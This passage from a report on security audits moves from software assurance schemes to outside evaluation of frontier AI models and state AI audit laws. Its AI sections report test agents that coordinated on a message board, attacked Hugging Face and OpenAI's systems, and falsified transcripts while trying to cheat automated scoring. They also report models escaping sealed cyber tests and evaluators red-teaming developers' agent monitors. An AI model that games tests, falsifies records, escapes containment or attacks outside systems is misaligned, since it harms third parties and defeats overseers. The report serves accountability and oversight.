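| How long the result lasts | It covers a past period, and buyers usually expect a new report each year | Three years, with yearly checks | Indefinitely, if the company keeps reporting and passes yearly assessments |
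| What the buyer receives | A confidential report that includes the tests and exceptions | A short certificate | The security plan, the assessor's report and later updates |

In all three schemes, the company chooses and pays the examiner, who doesn't normally read the source code. But a SOC 2 report lets the buyer see individual tests, which a Common Criteria certificate does not.

### How the SolarWinds attackers used the build

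SolarWinds made Orion, a program many government agencies used to monitor their networks. Russian state hackers broke into the computers where the company built Orion. The security firm CrowdStrike, which helped investigate, found that their malware waited for an Orion build to begin, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and restored the original afterwards.

A programmer who opened the file before or after the build would therefore have seen clean code. SolarWinds signed the finished binary with its digital key and shipped it as an ordinary update in the spring of 2020. The signature proved that the file came from SolarWinds, but not that it matched the company's source code. Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected version. The attackers broke into far fewer of them, including nine federal agencies, and nobody noticed until December.

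An auditor who sampled code changes would have found that the right people had approved them. An independent rebuild from the stored code would have exposed the attack, but only if SolarWinds' builds were consistent enough for a mismatch to stand out.

ProPublica reports that after getting in through the weakness in the build, the hackers also exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product that the company had refused to fix despite an engineer's repeated warnings. Microsoft has defended that decision, saying it reviewed the issue several times.

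### The self-attestation form

In May 2021 President Biden issued an executive order on cybersecurity, intended to improve the security of the software that federal agencies buy. NIST published a set of secure development practices, and in September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to get signed statements from software companies that the companies followed some of these practices. The standard form for the statements was ready in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Requirements*.

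A senior company official signed the statement, attesting, among other things, that the company protected and monitored the computers it used to build software, tried to keep track of code from other suppliers, and checked its software for vulnerabilities. Because this was self-attestation, the company did not normally have to supply evidence.

The form cost little, and it covered the part of the process that had failed at SolarWinds. But SolarWinds did not know about the intruders, so an honest executive could have signed the form while the malware was running. The form's main benefit was probably that a careful executive would question the engineers before signing.

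In January 2025, President Biden ordered changes that would have written the statements into federal procurement rules and had officials check a sample of them against evidence. President Trump dropped the plan in June. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that many companies took this as a sign that the new administration disliked the form.

On 23 January 2026 the budget office's director, Russell Vought, withdrew the government-wide requirement for signed statements about software security. Each agency now sets its own policy, and may still use the form for these statements or ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it did not account for insecure hardware.

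"Unproven" was fair, since the form had been in use for less than two years. "Burdensome" is more doubtful, and the memorandum gives no figures to support it. Steve Lipner, the historian of the Orange Book, runs the software industry group SAFECode. His *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* says the group did not find the form especially burdensome and was more concerned that it covered only some of NIST's practices. But SAFECode's members tend to be large companies with established security teams, and a small supplier may have found the form harder to complete. An agency with good engineers could now ask better questions than those on the form, but an agency without them may not ask any questions at all.

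### The price of a false statement

A signed statement is more credible if lying is expensive. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An employee who learns of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money recovered. This gives the government a source of information that outside auditors lack.

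Erica Lenore, a former director at Illumina, did this in 2023. Illumina makes machines that read DNA. The government alleged that between 2016 and 2023 Illumina had sold agencies machines with vulnerable software, lacked an adequate security programme and falsely claimed to meet ISO and NIST standards. In July 2025 Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million, of which Lenore received $1.9 million, according to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. The case was settled without a finding of liability.

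Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $9.8 Million Settlement with Genetic Testing Company Illumina Inc* (2025) points out that the government considered the claims false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. This makes the law a better deterrent, because a company can be punished even if nobody attacks its product.

The risk of being caught still looks low. Mayer Brown (2026) counts fifteen settlements in cybersecurity cases since October 2021, more than half of them in fiscal year 2025. According to McLean's *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms Significant Upward Trajectory*, a Justice Department official said that nine settlements in the previous year totaled $52 million. The average was less than $6 million, which a large contractor can easily afford, though it may worry more about losing future contracts.

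The law also applies only to statements precise enough to be proved false. A court could decide whether a company separates its build computers, but hardly whether it "takes security seriously". With the standard form withdrawn, the government loses a set of precise statements it could have used in court, unless agencies write similar ones into their contracts.

### CMMC and outside assessors

The defence department has long asked contractors to score their own security. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses up to five for each requirement it fails to meet, so a score can fall below zero. LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, gave itself the full 110. Government assessors examined the company in 2024 and found that its real score was negative, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). In June 2026, LOGZONE agreed to a $507,144 settlement.

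The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to catch such scores before the department relied on them. The department introduced it in 2020 and simplified it a year later. At Level 1, which covers the least sensitive information, contractors assess themselves. Level 2 has the same 110 requirements that LOGZONE claimed to meet, and most contractors at this level would need an accredited outside firm to assess them every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, and government assessors carry out the assessments. The department expected about 35 per cent of its contractors to need the outside Level 2 assessment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025).

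Self-assessments under CMMC began in November 2025. Outside assessments were due to become a general requirement a year later, but on 13 July 2026, less than a month after the LOGZONE settlement, the department suspended them. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reports that small suppliers had complained about costs and long waits for assessors, and that some told Reuters they were reconsidering defence work. Contractors must still protect the information, and the government still assesses some of them itself.

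The department cited estimates that certification would cost a small business $593,800 with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. If these figures are right, most of the expense comes from meeting the requirements and documenting them, so dropping the outside assessor saves only about a third. It also removes the check that would have exposed LOGZONE. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the review by saying "Compliance doesn't equal security". That is true of self-assessments as well as outside assessments.

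Requiring fewer companies to be assessed may be a better way to save money. At a congressional hearing on 18 November, with the suspension still in force, Lyndon Lattie said his five-person company had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for Level 2, pay the assessor and fix any problems. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, he and other suppliers wanted officials to mark sensitive information more precisely, so that fewer companies would have to meet the requirements. Lattie said the department's task force had also concluded that this would help most.

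### Microsoft's engineers in China

Outside assessors can also miss something important. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that for nearly a decade Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the defence department's cloud systems. The department's rules barred foreigners from access to its most sensitive data, so Microsoft had the engineers send commands to American "digital escorts" with security clearances, who entered them into the system.

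The escorts often could not tell what the commands did. One job advertisement offered $18 an hour and required a security clearance, but listed technical skills only as desirable. A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement said that if someone ran a harmful program named "fix_servers.sh", the escorts "would have no idea". Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data and that it had other safeguards, including an internal review of requests. ProPublica found no attack that used the escorts, but logs of what they typed would not necessarily reveal one.

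Microsoft had held a FedRAMP authorisation for highly sensitive data since 2016, and the defence department had separately reviewed its cloud security. About two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft's 125-page security plan of February 2025 stated that a screened operator would escort "non-screened personnel", but it did not mention that these people could be foreigners working in China. The department's IT agency accepted the plan, according to ProPublica, which obtained a copy.

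Kratos, the assessor that Microsoft paid, said it determined "if security controls are documented accurately". Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. An assessor could confirm that every unscreened engineer had an escort, as the plan described, without asking where the engineer was or whether the escort understood the commands. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, called the episode a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor". His description is too generous to Microsoft, which knew about the citizenship rule and had designed the escort system to get around it.

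Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work after the report. In September the department banned cloud suppliers from using staff based in China on its systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by other foreign engineers, according to ProPublica. The ban is easier to enforce than an instruction to supervise foreign staff properly, because an auditor can compare maintenance logs with records of where people work.

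### When FedRAMP could not say no

FedRAMP's staff sometimes asked the right questions. In 2020 they began reviewing GCC High, a set of Microsoft office services for sensitive government data, and asked the company for diagrams showing where the data was encrypted as it moved between servers. Reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams. Microsoft never produced them in enough detail, even for its e-mail service, and blamed the lack of a clear standard for drawing them.

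After 480 hours of review, FedRAMP ended the authorisation process for Microsoft's GCC High in October 2023 and told the company it would have to start again. But the Justice Department had been using GCC High since 2020 and other agencies had followed, so refusing authorisation would have disrupted their work. A new FedRAMP team looked at two of GCC High's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks.

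The reviewers had evidently done their job, but their work made little difference because FedRAMP allowed agencies to deploy a service while it was still under review. A former reviewer also said that Coalfire and Kratos, two assessors hired by Microsoft, had privately admitted they struggled to get the information they needed. Kratos denied that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. If the reviewer's account is right, FedRAMP learned of the problem only through an informal conversation, perhaps because assessors hesitate to put such a complaint in a report their client is paying for.

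### FedRAMP's redesign

In 2025, FedRAMP began a redesign called 20x, which relies more on evidence that computers can collect and check automatically, such as whether every account on the lock service requires a second proof of identity at login. A company can update this kind of evidence much more often than a written security plan, so the agency is more likely to notice when a result stops being true.

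The new rules took effect for new 20x certifications on 4 July 2026. Companies must report every quarter, give notice of significant changes and disclose some security incidents within as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP will stop accepting applications under the older approach in June 2027, but existing certifications will remain active until at least the end of 2028.

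Automation should make the checks quicker and more frequent, but they will still cover only what someone has thought to include. A program could confirm every hour that an escort was present at each Microsoft session without revealing that the engineer giving the commands was in China.

Someone also has to judge the evidence. By 2026 FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. The agency that houses it told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role was "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. Many agencies lack the staff to do this and will probably keep relying on assessors paid by the cloud companies.

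## What governments and outside evaluators can examine in frontier AI models, 2023 to 2026

Britain and the United States have tried to depend less on assessors paid by developers. Since 2023, both governments have employed their own specialists to test frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models when released. The specialists mostly test what a model can do. They would learn little from reading its source code, because the model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, the numbers set during training.

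### Testing by agreement

In November 2023 Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where leading developers backed a plan for governments to test new models before and after release. The same month, Britain set up a testing institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST.

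CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The developer's consent | Agreements with five developers |
| Models | Models from several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI | Models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI |
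| Versions with safeguards off | Not stated for its best-known test, of Claude Mythos Preview | Developers may provide them |
| Time allowed | Not stated for Mythos Preview | Testing can take place before and after release |
| Publication | Publishes results for named models | Has published results for some models |
| Power to delay a release | None | None under the agreements |

Versions without safeguards matter because a public model may refuse a dangerous request. From refusals alone, a tester can learn about the safeguards but not what the model could do if someone got around them. Under the American agreements, developers may choose whether to reduce or remove safeguards for national security tests, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

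The UK institute has also not said whether Anthropic gave it Mythos Preview's weights or any internal records. If a test by either institute goes badly, the developer still decides whether to release the model.

### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the institute tested the model's ability to attack computer systems.

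The institute began with short exercises in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time. Each exercise tests a single skill, however, and a real attack may require dozens of linked steps.

For a more realistic test, the institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

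A success here is strong evidence, because a model could hardly complete 32 linked steps by luck. A failure is much weaker evidence, because the institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. The model also failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated network with industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the network's ordinary computers, so the institute drew no conclusion about its skill with industrial systems.

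In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts, two equally capable versions could easily differ by three successes. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement because no model had finished it before.

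Both simulations were easier to attack than many real targets because they had no staff defending them and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model could also attack well-defended ones.

The institute's staff also told the model to attack, so the results are no evidence of whether it would attack without being asked, or of whether Anthropic's safeguards would stop a customer from asking. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results mean much outside the settings tested.

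Test results also go out of date quickly, and a government that relied on a year-old result would badly underestimate current models. In November 2025 the institute estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

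Anthropic itself considered Mythos too powerful for general release, so the test did not show whether the institute could persuade a developer to hold back a model the developer wanted to sell.

### Checking a developer's own account of its risks

Developers also publish risk reports arguing that they have the dangers of their models under control. Evaluators can check only part of such an argument by testing the model. They also need to know how the company trained the model, how its staff use it and what the company does when the model misbehaves.

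METR, an American non-profit, has done much of this work. It began as a team called ARC Evals, which tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The team could not test the final version or retrain the model to see what else it might do. Anthropic gave METR far more access when it asked METR to review a pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model will secretly work against its developer. According to METR (2025), Anthropic shared internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees.

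For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and a draft of an internal Anthropic review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR then judged whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable, which gave readers a second opinion on the parts they could not see. Buyers who rely on a Common Criteria certificate cannot read the laboratory's confidential report either, but they have only the certifier's assessment of it.

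METR has also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that assessed the danger of a catastrophe if the company's models automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) considered, among other things, whether Anthropic had provided enough evidence for its main claims. The report relied heavily on confidential evidence, including a survey of how staff used the models, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold this evidence from the public. METR (2026) published both the original and updated reviews, explained the differences between them, and expected Anthropic to change the public report as the updated review described. Readers can therefore check whether Anthropic made the changes, though nobody can force it to make them.

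METR has extended the approach to other companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also shared the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. This access let METR study models that customers could not yet use.

Evaluators have also attacked the software that companies use to monitor their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one person from METR and one from Redwood. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. Developers that cite their monitoring as a reason for confidence should welcome such tests,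 which may reveal gaps before an agent finds them.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood investigate on its premises.

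Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack grew out of the agents' attempts to cheat on the test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for information about how the automatic scoring worked.

OpenAI set most of the limits on the investigation. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope.

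The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. By the end of six days they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The extra material led them to expand and revise their report significantly, so a company's first selection of records can mislead even when the company cooperates.

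The evaluators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, or question the model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They could still check whether the transcripts were complete by comparing them with a second set of records, the messages on the board. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board.

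The records were not fully reliable, because the agents had deliberately falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found, however, were small experiments that were easy to spot.

The three investigators also could not read so much text in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They found that these agents made mistakes and tended to describe misconduct too charitably. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out. Using another developer's model for part of the analysis would have been a sensible precaution, if OpenAI had been willing to let such a model read its confidential records.

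OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. The investigators could state whether it had removed anything important, and they reported that it had removed nothing important beyond the redactions noted in the text. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Wijk and colleagues also write that they knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and disclosing the pressure makes their report more credible. But any evaluator who needs a developer's invitation to return will face the same pressure.

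METR had proposed in July that an investigation of this kind should also cover the causes of the misbehaviour in training and whether the planned repairs would work. The Decoder reported that such an investigation could take weeks or months. The six days at OpenAI gave investigators a much clearer account of what the agents had done in July than of why they had done it.

### When tests reach real systems

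The Hugging Face incident began as a test, and other tests also reached real targets. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from cyber tests that were supposed to be sealed off, then entered outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. By September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

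Anthropic temporarily suspended external cyber testing. On 31 August it disclosed that it had resumed the testing with stronger isolation, real-time monitoring and stricter requirements for outside testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). The suspension was reasonable, but it prevented outsiders from checking the ability that had caused the incidents.

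Developers have reason to worry about where an evaluator keeps a model or its records, because evaluators can be attacked. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave it access to public AI models and had later probed its computers for weaknesses. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

This danger justifies limits on who may run an agent with its safeguards off and what equipment they may use. It is a weaker reason to withhold documents from evaluators. Reading transcripts on the developer's premises cannot cause an accidental break-in at another company, and copying the files would be difficult if the developer controlled the computers.

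### The promise of employee-level access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Later that month both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, signed a voluntary White House document agreeing to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

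Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic would pay for it, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has enough staff for a large job, but a critical report could put its much larger business with Anthropic at risk.

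METR's arrangement with Anthropic is more convincing. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customers' data, legally privileged information and details of how the company designs its models.

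Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. METR was the only evaluator with this degree of access. Others, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval before publishing.

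OpenAI took longer to announce any evaluators, and before it did, it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, evaluators who rely on conversations with staff will learn less.

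On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably from METR's at Anthropic:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redactions in set categories, but no veto |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
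| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. The blogger thezvi quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

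Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the missing confirmation limits its conclusions. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from rumours, and Apollo's right to report refusals discourages OpenAI from refusing too often. But an employee's warning about something that left no written record might never become public.

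By the end of November, the promises had led to signed agreements and, at Anthropic, to evaluators starting work. METR had also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. OpenAI's evaluators had hardly begun. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* appeared on 13 November, so the six-week pilot could barely finish before the new year, and Apollo's four months of work would last well into 2027.

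### Developers' reasons and evaluators' objections

Critics quickly pointed out that OpenAI's terms fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots", and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve individual members of the teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the magazine's criticism.

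The choice of subjects is another weakness. As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Boeing's case showed that regulators need this kind of check, because Boeing's staff knew about a dangerous test result that never reached the FAA.

OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. The terms also give evaluators more access than most outsiders had before. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that evaluators may see source code, training data and saved versions of models where an assessment needs them.

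Anthropic says it won't publish everything because some of its safety records could help people misuse its models, and others, such as details of its computing power and training, would help competitors. These are good reasons to withhold records from the public, but not from a few trusted evaluators bound to confidentiality. Anthropic has accepted this argument, and its agreement with METR makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that broader access is impractical.

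METR wants evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and computer systems as an employee studying the same question. The Hugging Face investigation supports this, because the investigators' first set of transcripts was incomplete and they had to ask for the rest. An evaluator who can search the records directly does not need to know in advance what to ask for. Such access would expose more secrets to more people, so the developer would have to vet the evaluators, as Britain vetted the staff of the Huawei centre.

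Funding also limits evaluators' independence. METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments and said in August that donors had committed about $71 million to it in six months. Few other groups could raise that much, and evaluators without donors will probably have to charge the companies they assess.

Anthropic has compared its system to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The two are similar in the access they give, but bank examiners work for and report to the government, and they have legal authority. The European Union's AI law lets officials demand access to a model. Elsewhere, evaluators can stay only while the developer agrees.

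## Audit duties for AI developers, 2024 to 2026

Legislators have begun to require AI developers to accept outside evaluation, which had been voluntary. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets officials evaluate the most capable models themselves, and an Illinois law of July 2026 will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to publish their safety plans but not to undergo an audit.

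| Measure | What someone checks | Who checks, and who pays | What the public sees | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whether a model complies with the Act or poses a systemic risk | The European Commission or experts it appoints; article 92 does not say who pays | Article 92 requires no publication | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of the model |
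| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework and the Act's disclosure rules | A private auditor whom the developer chooses and pays | A summary and a redacted report | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | No audit | Nobody outside the company | The developer's framework and reports on new models | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
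| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whether auditors are competent and independent | A state agency; auditors pay to register | A register of auditors and the criteria for approving them | The auditor can lose its registration or designation |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit | Nobody outside the company | The developer's framework | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| White House Accord | Internal controls | An outside auditor | No legal duty to publish | No legal penalty |

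### The European Union's own evaluations

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The office may evaluate a model if the developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether it complies with the Act. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger that could spread widely across the EU, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

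The Commission can then demand access to the model through an API (a connection that lets outside software send requests to the model) or by other technical means, including its source code. The Commission must state its reasons, a deadline and the fine for refusing. Article 92 doesn't mention model weights. The phrase about other technical means may cover them, but a developer could dispute that reading.

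Under article 101, a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for refusing access. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. These are the strongest powers in the table. But article 92 allows officials to evaluate a model without requiring it, so a developer could go for years without an evaluation. The power to fine these developers also came later than the rest of the rules for their models. The Act's original timetable set it for August 2026.

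### Disclosure without an audit

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, their own plan for preventing their models from contributing to a catastrophe. An earlier version of the bill would also have required a yearly independent audit, with the results going to the state's attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators removed this requirement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, doesn't require an independent audit either, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

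Both states can punish a developer for a false statement, much as the US government can punish a contractor under the False Claims Act. The threat is useful only if someone discovers the falsehood. Without an auditor, the state would have to rely mainly on employees or an accident to reveal it.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 goes further than either state law in one respect, because its six corporate signatories agreed to work with an outside auditor. They also agreed to internal controls and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law, though breaking a public promise might embarrass it.

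### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The Act takes effect in January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

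Each developer must write a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it protects unreleased model weights. A model is catastrophically dangerous if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the framework and the Act's rules on publication and honest statements.

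Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) rightly describes the Act's audit requirement as a significant step beyond relying on developers' own documents. The requirement fills a gap in OpenAI's voluntary arrangements, under which no evaluator checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. But the developer still writes the rules that the auditor checks. If the ministry's lock company had promised to test only one lock a year, an auditor could truthfully report that it had kept its promise. Companies can narrow a Common Criteria evaluation in the same way, by claiming little in the security target. The Illinois Act also fines a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

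The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. The developer may require auditors to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying, as software companies do in their source code rooms. The Act doesn't expressly give auditors a right to interview staff or test a model. An auditor could argue that some of this is necessary, but a developer could reply that employees aren't "materials".

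Oddly, the Act gives the auditor no explicit duty to check that the developer has reported every critical safety incident to the state. The developer must report an incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger, but this requirement is in a different section from the one the auditor checks. The auditor would examine whether the framework has a procedure for handling incidents and whether staff followed it. Someone should also check that the reports were made, because a company can leave out important information, as Boeing did when it didn't report a simulator test.

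The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. If they ask for access to the report itself, the developer may still redact it.

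The Illinois Act lets a developer redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer decides what to remove and must describe what kind of information it removed and why, but the Act gives the auditor no express right to comment. Illinois should have copied METR's right to comment publicly on Anthropic's redactions, because officials who see only the redacted report can't easily judge what is missing.

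Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, and the Act does not let the state stop a release because of a bad audit. The maximum fine for a repeated violation, $3 million, is 0.6 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the Act covers. Developers may therefore worry more about publication than about the fine. A company reported to have broken its own safety rules could lose customers, and the report could help someone who sues under another law over an injury.

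### California's rules for auditors

California is regulating auditors before it requires frontier developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the subject in September 2026.

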